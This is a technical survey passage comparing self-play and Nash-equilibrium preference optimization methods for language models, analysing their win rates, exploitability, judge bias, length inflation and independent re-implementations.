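Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a language model, so the researchers who propose these methods report win rates instead. Their model and another model answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. The published win rates are good evidence that self-play produces answers that judges prefer, but much weaker evidence that training approaches a Nash equilibrium.

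### A typical run

The SPPO experiments of Wu and colleagues show the usual recipe. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and took about 60,000 prompts from a public collection called UltraFeedback. They divided the prompts into three parts and used one part per round. Each round went as follows:

1. The current model wrote five different responses to each prompt.
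2. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared the five responses with one another. It reads two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better.
3. Averaging these probabilities gave each response an estimated win rate against the current model. The average includes a tie of the response with itself, so a response that was certain to beat the other four got 90%.
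4. Training kept the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores and fitted the SPPO loss to their estimated win rates.
5. The resulting model wrote the responses for the next round.

Wu and colleagues trained for three rounds. Each round ended after a single pass through about 20,000 prompts, whether or not the model had converged. With 64 prompts per batch, that is roughly 310 gradient steps per round.

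They then scored the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. Because model judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the effect of length. The Mistral model's length-controlled win rate rose from 17.11% to 24.79%, then 26.89% and finally 28.53%. The same procedure raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate from 22.92% to 38.77%.

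The detailed win rates that the theory requires seem to matter little for this score. When Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from only the selected winner and loser instead of all five responses, the final score was 28.26%, almost the same as before. PairRM still used all five responses to choose the pair, so the choice of training examples may matter more than the precision of their targets.

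### The runs of 2023 and 2024

The models in the early runs are far out of date, so their scores are useful only for comparing methods. In the earliest of these experiments, from December 2023, the Nash-MD team trained models to summarize text and compared 14 policies in pairs, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Each weight in the table is the starting model's share of the mixture that Nash-MD uses as its opponent.

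| Policy | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against RLHF baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF baseline | 99.0% | – |
| Pure self-play (weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Weight 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Weight 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Weight 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Weight 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Best response to the starting model (weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

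The policy with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others. But across neighbouring weights the results go from 59.8% to 51.9% and back up to 56.1%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs can change a result by several percentage points. The decline at high weights is too large and too regular to be due to chance.

The policy that trained only against the starting model was the worst at beating it, probably because a model that already wins nearly every comparison gets almost no further signal from them. An opponent that improves along with the model keeps the comparisons informative. This is a practical argument for self-play that doesn't depend on preference cycles or equilibria.

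The experiment also compared the final policy with an averaged one, which is rarely done. Two runs used a moving average of past weights as the opponent. This averaged policy beat the final policy 65.9% of the time in one run and 48.0% in the other. Averaging weights isn't the same as mixing policies, so the comparison doesn't test the theorems about the average policy.

The Nash-MD team declined to rank the methods. The RLHF baseline learned from a reward model and the other methods from a preference model, so differences between those two models could explain some of the results. The team also used the same settings for every game-based method instead of tuning each one.

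Tuning matters in the SPPO results too. After one round, Wu and colleagues got nearly the same length-controlled scores with the DPO, IPO and SPPO losses (23.81%, 23.78% and 24.79%). By the third round, SPPO scored 28.53% and their own version of iterative DPO scored 22.30%. But an iterative DPO model from the company Snorkel, which used the same starting model, prompts and preference model, scored 26.39%. The two implementations of iterative DPO therefore differed by 4.1 points, which is more than SPPO's 2.1-point lead over the better one. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a simple win rate near 28% is about 1.6 points.

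The practical version of DNO used GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, as a teacher. According to Tsai and colleagues, the largest of the original runs had six rounds and about ten times as many prompts as their own re-implementation, and it brought a 7B model to a length-controlled win rate of 33%. GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses, supplied the additional high-quality answers, wrote the answers that the model had to beat, and judged the benchmark comparisons, so the result could largely reflect imitation of GPT-4 Turbo.

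INPO did better without a proprietary model in its training. Tsai and colleagues give its score as 42.6% when it started from a version of Llama-3-8B that had learned only from example answers. They also cite a score of 44.7% for SimPO, a contrastive method that assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and doesn't look for an equilibrium. A method can therefore score above 40% without using a game, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because SimPO started from a different version of Llama-3-8B.

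### Longer runs and newer algorithms

Wang and colleagues' experiments with Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) support the idea that training against a changing opponent helps. They trained Gemma-2B on safety-related prompts for three rounds and asked GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of the starting model. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one round (most of the rest were ties), 69.9% after two and 79.5% after three. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won only 30.1%, lost 15.7% and tied 54.2%. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 questions, which would be too few for small differences to mean much, but the differences here are large.

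Wang and colleagues also found that updating the reference policy worked better than keeping it fixed. They interpret this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. A simpler explanation may be that when the reference moves, the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to its starting point, so the model can change more. Gains on broader tests were small. After four rounds, Llama-3-8B's average on six academic benchmarks had risen from 33.16 to 33.95.

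The COMAL team trained Qwen2-1.5B for much longer than most experiments, up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the UltraFeedback prompts. Each iteration took about five hours on eight GPUs, so a full run took nearly 1,700 GPU-hours. The team used the same 8B preference model for training comparisons and for evaluation, because they wanted to measure how well each algorithm optimized the preferences it had trained on.

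| Best checkpoint | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against COMAL |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 67.3% | 44.1% |
| INPO, smaller steps | 77.0% | 44.8% |
| INPO, larger steps | 73.7% | 48.7% |
| COMAL | 74.5% | – |

COMAL was the only method whose best checkpoint beat all the others, but it beat INPO with larger steps by only 51.3% to 48.7%, which is indistinguishable from a tie on 805 prompts. COMAL was identical to that version of INPO for the first two passes. The team then updated COMAL's reference policy, and COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass, while INPO declined earlier. They also cut the step size to a fifth to make training more stable, so the reference update may not be the only reason COMAL improved for longer.

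Zhang and colleagues report larger gains for ONPO, which uses the previous round's comparisons to anticipate the next opponent. They took eight responses per prompt and an 8B preference model, and they ran the competing methods themselves:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 28.3% | 22.2% | 31.9% |
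| SPPO | 33.1% | 38.5% | 24.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 44.2% | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 48.6% | 29.7% | 36.4% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user questions, again with a GPT-4 model as judge.

Zhang and colleagues say these results align with ONPO's better bound on the duality gap, but the bound can't explain them. Even in its corrected form, 4D/T, the bound after three rounds is below the gap's maximum of 1 only if D is less than 0.75, which would require the starting model to give every possible response a probability of at least 47%. The theorem for the last policy also requires a step size of at most 1/8, but the reported runs used values between about 67 and 200. ONPO also fits two policies in each round while INPO fits one, so extra optimization might account for part of ONPO's advantage.

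Zhang and colleagues note that practitioners typically use about three rounds, which would make it feasible to deploy the mixture of all their policies. They nevertheless release the last policy, as is customary. Comparing the mixture with the last policy would have taken little extra work and would have shown whether the choice matters at this scale.

The EGPO team trained Gemma-2-2B on safety-related prompts for ten epochs. They treated the preferences of another copy of Gemma-2-2B as the true preferences and used that same copy to judge the final models. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD and 71.9% for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53% to 56% of the time and MPO 51% to 53%, depending on the checkpoints.

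Nash-MD-PG, the gradient version of Nash-MD, beat the reference policy only 55% of the time in the EGPO experiments. In the original summarization runs, it beat the starting model about 98% of the time. The tasks and judges differed, but a gap this wide is a reason not to judge an algorithm by its performance as someone else's baseline. The EGPO team used a public library's implementation of Nash-MD-PG and wrote their own code for most of the other methods.

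Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization extends the game beyond two players. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash learning to image-generating diffusion models, describes this extension as able to represent richer preference structures. The usual guarantee of winning at least half the time against any rival relies on von Neumann's theorem, which covers two-player constant-sum games, and it need not hold for an equilibrium among several players.

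### Nash Prox and the strength of online DPO

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on Gemma-3-4B. They trained the model on example answers, then used each method to adjust a small set of added weights. They used a Gemma-2-2B model for the comparisons and Gemma-3-27B to judge the results on new prompts.

| Row against column | Starting model | Online DPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
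| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for the comparisons between trained models are about ±1.7 points, so none of these wins is likely to be due to the chance selection of test prompts. The intervals don't measure how much the results would vary between repeated training runs.

Online DPO's win over online IPO doesn't contradict the theorems, even though only online IPO has the regularized equilibrium as its stationary point. With similar settings, online DPO's penalty is effectively weaker, so it can move further from the reference policy, and a policy that does so can beat the regularized equilibrium. The judge was also a different model from the oracle. Still, this property gave online IPO no visible advantage here.

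This comparison omits Nash-MD and EGPO, so it remains unclear how Nash Prox performs against either on a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues estimated that each would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration with the available software. The bottleneck for Nash-MD was sampling from the mixture of two models, and for EGPO it was repeatedly moving the optimizer's data in and out of memory.

### Why win rates don't establish equilibrium

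A win rate against one rival π' can only give a lower bound on exploitability:

exploitability(π) ≥ 1/2 − P(π ≻ π')

If π loses, the bound is positive and proves that π isn't a Nash policy of the original game. A win doesn't settle whether π is a Nash policy, because a stronger opponent may exist. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays paper wins every game against one that always plays rock, yet it has the highest possible exploitability, 0.5.

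Comparisons with a fixed opponent can rank trained models in the wrong order. In the summarization experiment, the RLHF baseline had a higher win rate against the starting model than the best Nash-MD policy did (99.0% versus 98.2%), but lost to that policy in direct comparison. In the COMAL experiment, INPO with smaller steps had the highest win rate against the starting model but lost to both COMAL and INPO with larger steps. AlpacaEval has the same weakness because it compares every model's answers with the same GPT-4 Turbo answers.

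The SPPO experiments contain some evidence that the final model was not at equilibrium. When Wu and colleagues compared their models using PairRM, the oracle that defined the game, SPPO beat IPO in the first two rounds but lost to it in the third. The third-round SPPO model was therefore exploitable in its own game, though perhaps only slightly. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had learned to exploit PairRM's preference for long answers. GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred SPPO, which makes it the better model in practice but not necessarily the better solution to the game PairRM defined.

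Re-ranking also suggests that the final SPPO model still had room to improve in the original game. At an equilibrium of that game, every response the policy gives has the same win rate against the policy, so using the oracle to choose among those responses should bring no systematic benefit. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses from the final model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.53% to 32.13%. This suggests that PairRM could still distinguish better responses from worse ones after training, although the evidence is indirect because GPT-4 Turbo, not PairRM, judged the test.

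None of the language-model results above measures exploitability. A practical test would freeze the trained model and train a new opponent to beat it, with the original oracle as judge. The opponent's success would give only a lower bound on exploitability, but the test would be far more demanding than measuring a win rate against a model that was never trained to beat this one.

The evidence on cycling is equally limited. Wu and colleagues found that each new SPPO, IPO and DPO model beat its predecessors when scored by PairRM. But three rounds are probably too few to reveal a cycle, and under multiplicative weights each new policy beats the previous one even while the policies spiral outward. The COMAL experiment ran longer, for 42 iterations, and some methods got worse. This could be cycling, but overfitting to the oracle would look much the same.

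The summarization table contains a cycle, but its margins are too small to mean anything. RLHF beat pure self-play in 51.1% of comparisons, pure self-play beat the policy with a weight of 0.5 in 50.1%, and that policy beat RLHF in 50.1%. In the EGPO team's results, MPO beat both Nash-MD and the reference policy, and Nash-MD beat the reference policy, so there is no cycle. The team bases its claim of non-transitive preferences on MPO beating Nash-MD directly but doing slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy.

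Average win rates could also hide cycling. A model might cycle on many prompts but be at a different point in the cycle on each, so its gains on some prompts cancel its losses on others. Detecting this would require comparing early and late checkpoints on each prompt separately, with many samples per prompt and the training oracle as judge.

### When the judge resembles the oracle

Experimenters should use the training oracle to check whether an algorithm solved its game, but they need a judge that doesn't share the oracle's mistakes to check whether the answers improved.

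| Method | Model in training | Training oracle | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo |
| DNO | A 7B model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MPO (safety test) | Gemma-2B | Preference model built on Gemma-2B | GPT-4o |
| COMAL | Qwen2-1.5B | 8B preference model built on Llama 3 | Same as oracle |
| ONPO | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 8B preference model built on Llama 3 | GPT-4 Turbo |
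| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | Preference model built on Gemma-2-2B | Same as oracle |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Preference model built on Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-27B |

Tsai and colleagues cite measurements of "preference leakage", a judge's bias towards models trained on data that a related model generated. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had generated the data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the generator belonged to the same family. For DNO, GPT-4 Turbo was both generator and judge. Nash Prox is a milder case because its oracle compared responses but didn't write any, though the policy, oracle and judge all came from Google's Gemma family.

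A judge from a different family can still make mistakes that a model learns to exploit. Tsai and colleagues mention an adversarial test in which a program gave the same specially written response to every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. None of the trained models above did anything like this, but the test shows that useless responses can get a high win rate, so human judgments of these models would have been valuable.

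### SPIN is self-play with a different target

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) starts from prompts with human-written or other expert answers, whereas the methods above use preferences between arbitrary responses. In each round, the previous model π_t answers each prompt. Training then uses the same DPO loss as the practical version of DNO, but the expert answer is always the winner, and no oracle checks whether the model's answer is better.

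Li and colleagues show that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics in which a system learns to copy an expert. The game has two different roles. A scorer tries to give expert answers higher scores than the model's answers, while the model tries to produce answers that score well. In its basic form the game is

max over r, min over π of E_expert[r(y)] − E_π[r(y)]

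with an extra term to restrict the score r. If a KL penalty of strength β keeps the model close to π_t while it maximizes the score, its best response is proportional to π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π(y)/π_t(y)) plus a constant, which cancels when the loss compares two answers. One network can therefore play both roles.

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *IRIS* that SPIN's solution is the distribution of the expert answers. This can differ greatly from a Nash policy. Suppose experts answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, but people who compare the two prefer B in 90% of cases. SPIN aims to reproduce the 60/40 split, whereas the Nash policy always answers B.

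SPIN's training signal also fades as the model approaches its target. At the start of a round, π equals π_t and the average gradient of the loss is

−(β/2) E_expert[∇log π(y)]

The term for the model's own answers averages to zero, so the first step is ordinary supervised training on the expert answers. That step also averages to zero once the model matches the expert distribution. Liao and colleagues say this makes later rounds unstable. Their method adjusts the loss as the gap between the model and the expert distribution closes, and in their tests it did better with 26,000 expert answers than supervised training did with 200,000.

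Li and colleagues identify a further problem with SPIN, which tries to separate an expert answer from the model's even when the expert answer is no better. Nothing then stops the implicit score from growing without limit, so they add a penalty that keeps it bounded. They also fit SPPO and INPO into the same framework by treating preferred responses as examples to imitate and rejected responses as examples to avoid. But in those two methods the preferred responses come from the current model, so what counts as an expert answer changes as the model improves. This is why preference-based self-play can, in principle, exceed the quality of its initial examples.

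### Use in released models

Wu and colleagues have published the SPPO code. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, includes an implementation of Nash-MD-PG. Tiapkin and colleagues also used TRL for their Gemma experiments.

The experiments above, like the public tools and research models, don't show whether any company has trained a commercial assistant with a Nash objective. Zhang and colleagues name InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Claude as successes of RLHF with a reward model, not of Nash learning.

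The practical version of DNO is essentially iterative DPO, so even a detailed technical report might not show whether a model's training was game-theoretic. Snorkel's public Mistral model, for example, went through three rounds of iterative DPO with PairRM as the oracle. One could describe that training as an approximate search for a Nash equilibrium or as repeated DPO without any game, and the model would be the same.

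## Degradation, length growth and an independent re-implementation

Most published training runs stop after three rounds, when scores are usually still rising. In longer runs, scores can fall, and in nearly all runs the answers grow longer. An outside group's re-implementation of DNO shows how much the results depend on details of the training recipe.

### SPPO after the third round

Wu and colleagues wrote that iterative DPO and IPO tend to get worse on other benchmarks as they optimize the PairRM score, whereas SPPO improves consistently. Their own runs lasted three rounds. Tang and colleagues, who developed RSPO, repeated the Mistral-7B run with SPPO's default settings and continued it to nine:

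| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.4% | 27.4% | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.5% | 30.2% | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.9% | 30.1% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.5% | 28.3% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaks in round 3 and is 4.7 points lower by round 9. The raw win rate peaks in round 6 and ends 1.2 points below its round-3 value, which is within the margin of error for 805 prompts. The final model's answers therefore won about as often as those from round 3, but were two thirds longer. Much of the decline in the length-controlled rate comes from the benchmark's adjustment for length.

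Tang and colleagues suggest that the model was over-optimizing PairRM, which probably overrates some kinds of answer. The model may also have overfitted to the prompts, since each round used a third of them and later rounds had to reuse them.

### Penalties that lengthen or shorten answers

RSPO adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with the distance measured by chi-squared or KL divergence. With Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 28.5% for SPPO, 30.0% with a chi-squared penalty, 34.2% with reverse KL, and 35.4% with forward and reverse KL together. The penalties also made the answers more varied. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers overlap with each other, fell from 0.758 to 0.691 with reverse KL and to 0.714 with the combination.

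The two kinds of KL affect length in opposite directions. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so it grows when the trained model stops giving answers that the starting model often gives, including short ones. In the Mistral experiments, a stronger forward penalty produced shorter answers and a lower raw win rate, while a stronger reverse penalty increased both. The results for Llama-3-8B after three rounds show a similar pattern:

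| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| Forward KL | 36.6% | 1,948 |
| Reverse KL | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 41.8% | 2,465 |

Simple over-optimization does not easily explain the effect of the reverse KL penalty. Llama's answers averaged about 1,900 characters before training. They grew by about 600 characters with the penalty and by about 170 without it, although a penalty for moving away from the starting model might be expected to keep them near their original length.

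A direct comparison of the Mistral models raises the same doubt. With PairRM as judge, RSPO's third-round model beat SPPO's 57% of the time. If SPPO's model were worse because it had exploited PairRM's mistakes, PairRM should have preferred it. The penalty seems to have improved training by PairRM's own standard. The result also means SPPO's model has an exploitability of at least about 0.07 in the game it was trained on.

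When Tang and colleagues replaced PairRM with an 8B general preference model, SPPO did about as well on Llama-3-8B as RSPO had done with PairRM. The better oracle raised the score by about five points, roughly as much as RSPO's penalty did. Using both added only another 0.44 points, as one would expect if they fix the same problem.

The size of RSPO's advantage is uncertain. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each starting model, while SPPO kept its default settings. With Gemma-2-2B the gain was only 1.3 points. The penalty also looks too weak to have such a large effect. If the step size was still SPPO's 1,000, an answer that wins 90% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 400. Once the log-ratio reaches 10, the opposing gradient from the reverse KL penalty is about 1% as large as the gradient from the self-play loss. Repeated runs would show how much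 of the gain is due to chance.

### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, looked for the problem in individual comparisons. (This is not the team that analysed optimistic multiplicative weights.) They compared the winning and losing answers in SPPO's training pairs using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. PairRM often gave the two answers very different win rates even when the similarity between their vectors was above 0.9.

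SPPO converts such verdicts directly into training targets. With a step size of 1,000, if two answers have win rates of 90% and 10%, the targets are to multiply the first answer's probability by e^400 and divide the second's by the same amount. If the answers mean the same thing, the network can separate them only by learning incidental differences in wording.

The first correction shrinks the target according to the similarity S:

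corrected win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S)(P − 1/2)

When S = 0.9, a win rate of 90% becomes 54%, and the target log-ratio falls from 400 to 40. The second correction adds λ h(y₁)·h(y₂) to the loss, where h(y) is the model's final hidden state for an answer, scaled to length one. Minimizing this product pushes the two hidden states apart. Chen and colleagues include it because they worry that the first correction removes so much of the training signal that the network could learn to represent different answers almost identically.

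S doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so the corrected game is still constant-sum and the usual theorem about the average policy applies to it. But its equilibrium can differ from that of the original game. The first correction never reverses a majority, so a Condorcet winner remains the Nash policy. In a cycle, the weights can change a lot. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, all by the same margin. The original Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If y1 and y2 have a similarity of 0.9 and neither resembles y3, the corrected equilibrium gives y3 less than 5% of the time.

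Chen and colleagues also bound how far the second correction can move the equilibrium. With λ = 1, as in their experiments, the bound on exploitability is 2, which is four times the maximum possible value, so it is uninformative.

In the ablations on Llama-3-8B, SPPO's length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 44.8%. It rose to 46.2% with the first correction, 45.2% with the second and 47.5% with both. Two other embedding models gave 46.9% and 47.7%. These scores are higher than the SPPO scores above because they come from a newer GPT-4 Turbo judge. The gains are consistent, but each configuration has only one reported score, and the standard error of a simple win rate at this level is about 1.8 points.

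The ablations also lack an important control, a run that shrinks all targets by the same factor. The first correction shrinks the target for every pair with positive similarity, so it works partly like a smaller step size. The control would show whether similarity matters.

The evidence that SPPO degenerates is thin. Chen and colleagues describe a "severe performance collapse" on Arena-Hard, where SPPO's score with Llama-3-8B fell from 31.0 in the first round to 29.8 in the third. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of ten, the model fell from 8.01 to 7.93. Over the same rounds, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.7% to 38.8%, and the Mistral version improved on all three benchmarks. These results don't establish that PairRM's well-documented overconfidence makes models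 worse.

Like SPPO, INPO can decline in later rounds. In tests by Nan and colleagues, its average Arena-Hard score over three runs fell from 52.4 to 50.8 between the second and third rounds.

### Re-implementing DNO

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of DNO's practical version. They had run the experiments in the second half of 2024, so the models are old. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds, using a different third of the UltraFeedback prompts in each:

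1. The current model wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o supplied a sixth.
2. GPT-4o scored all six together on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. An answer with at least 5 points could be a winner. The loser had to score at least 2 points less, or 1 point less if the model's own answer had beaten GPT-4o's.
4. Training added a sample of earlier pairs, up to 30% of the previous round's and 15% of those from the round before.
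5. The model trained on these pairs with the DPO loss.

Tsai and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0 against two opponents, GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases, so the scores aren't comparable with those in other papers.

| Model | Round | Length-controlled, vs. GPT-4o | Raw, vs. GPT-4o | Length-controlled, vs. GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
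| Llama | Start | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| Llama | 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| Llama | 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| Llama | 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Mistral | Start | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Mistral | 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| Mistral | 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| Mistral | 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

Both models improved in every round against GPT-4o, and Llama finished with a higher score than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B (41.4%). Mistral levelled off against GPT-4-0613 after the second round, while its answers grew to more than five times their original length.

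Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset brought Llama to 37.0%, and supervised training on highly rated answers brought it to 33.7%. SPPO and online DPO ended below the starting model, at 31.3% and 29.9%. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about these two methods because they had barely tuned them, trying only two learning rates. Across their experiments, the choice between those two rates changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points, so a poorly tuned baseline could easily be misranked.

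The scoring doesn't require a proprietary model. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the Llama student reached 40.1% and kept 62% of its original gain. With Mistral Large as the annotator, the Mistral student reached 16.3% and kept 82%. Nobody recorded which model wrote the extra answers in these runs, so the runs may still have depended on GPT-4o.

### What the DNO ablations measure

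Tsai and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe in a separate set of Llama runs:

| Variant | Length-controlled, vs. GPT-4o | Raw, vs. GPT-4o | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |
| GPT-4o's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |

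Removing GPT-4o's answers lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points, and removing the earlier pairs lowered it by 8.9. The run without earlier pairs had started from a model with extra supervised training, and in a fairer comparison the drop is 9.9 points. Varying the number of samples per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points, and varying the minimum score gap from one to five changed it by at most 2.4.

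Four of the five variants have raw win rates within about one point of one another, so most of the apparent loss from removing a component comes from the length adjustment. The full procedure gave the longest answers, and nobody has validated the adjustment for answers of that length. In the fairer test of removing earlier pairs, however, the raw win rate fell too, by 3.5 points.

Differences between runs could also be large. The full procedure scored 45.3% in the main experiment, with answers of 3,786 characters, and 43.9% in the ablations, with answers of 5,324. A third version with the same score gap scored 37.7%, though it used separate scripts and a cap on training steps. This spread is as large as some of the effects in the table, and every score comes from a single run, so the ablations are suggestive at best.

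GPT-4o's many roles are a further problem. It wrote the extra answers, rated all the candidates, judged the benchmark and was one of the two opponents. Its answers were the winners in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs, depending on the round and the model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models becoming more like GPT-4o. GPT-4o was still the judge when the opponent was GPT-4-0613.

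Tsai and colleagues did not test the mixture of policies that DNO's convergence theorem covers. The mixture's raw win rate against a fixed opponent is the average of the individual models' win rates. For the three trained Llama models this is 45.3%, compared with 48.3% for the last model alone. The advantage of mixing would appear only against an opponent trained to exploit the model, which the experiments did not include.

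### Why the answers grow longer

Preference training without self-play also makes models' answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward to discourage length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the Arena-Hard score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

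A biased scorer can cause length growth. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DPO increased average length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. Switching to GRPO made the problem worse, because the model learned to get higher scores from a length-biased reward model by adding and answering its own questions. Penalties on length and KL divergence brought the average down to 1,220 tokens.

A preference for long answers explains the growth in length less convincingly for DNO. The scoring instructions reserved the sixth point for concise answers, and GPT-4o's answers were shorter on average than Llama's in every round. Even so, Llama's answers more than doubled in length when training used only pairs that GPT-4o's answer had won. The winners in those pairs might have been unusually long, but the training loss is also a plausible cause. About 5% of the main Llama model's answers reached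 or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The median length was 2,796 characters, well below the mean of 3,786, so some of the growth came from a small number of very long answers.

The DPO loss can have unintended effects even without self-play. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained the small model Pythia-410M on a fixed set of comparisons. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers grew by 14.5, as intended, but the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.9, making them about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell even more, while the model's most likely outputs became more likely.

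This is the weakness of pairwise losses that Wu and colleagues pointed out. Once a rejected answer is very unlikely, pushing it down further moves probability mainly to outputs that are already likely, whether or not anyone prefers them. Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push on a rejected answer as it becomes less likely. With this change, the preferred answers' log-probability rose by about 1.2, although the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew less. The experiment shows that the loss can favour outputs that no annotator preferred, but it doesn't explain why DNO's answers became longer.

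### Cycling, a flawed oracle or optimization error

A training run can go wrong in at least three ways. The policy may cycle around an equilibrium, as multiplicative weights does in rock-paper-scissors. It may exploit mistakes in the oracle, so that it gets better at the game while its answers get worse. Or the updates may simply fail to do what they should, because of the loss, the learning rate or noise. Each should leave a different pattern when saved checkpoints compete:

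| Cause | With the training oracle as judge | With an independent judge | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Checkpoints form a loop, with some later ones losing to much earlier ones | No steady improvement or decline | A mixture of checkpoints is harder to exploit than any one of them |
| Flawed oracle | Later checkpoints keep winning | Later checkpoints stop winning or start losing | A better oracle reduces the problem |
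| Optimization error | Later checkpoints stop winning or start losing, without a loop | Usually the same | Preferred answers lose probability; another learning rate changes the result |

Iterative IPO in the original SPPO experiments is the closest match to a flawed oracle. PairRM preferred each new IPO model to the earlier ones, but over three rounds the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% to 20.1% while average length grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. The raw win rate rose from 20.8% to 22.5%, however, so the decline comes from the adjustment for length, as in SPPO's later rounds, and is weak evidence that the answers got worse.

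A flawed oracle may also explain SPPO's later decline, since a better oracle improved its results. But Tang and colleagues don't report how PairRM would rank the nine checkpoints, which would test their explanation. If PairRM also ranked round 3 above round 9, exploiting PairRM could not fully explain the decline. DNO's loss makes optimization error a serious possibility, but the published results don't include the log-probabilities needed to check.

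None of these experiments shows that a policy was cycling. SPPO's answers grew longer in all nine rounds, so its policy wasn't cycling between long and short answers, though it could have been cycling in content. Poor exploration, as in the game that Nan and colleagues constructed for INPO, would make results stall rather than decline.

Researchers already compare checkpoints this way in other kinds of self-play. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), simulated badminton players from different stages of training played 200 rallies against each opponent in a fixed pool. Later players usually beat earlier ones, but not always.

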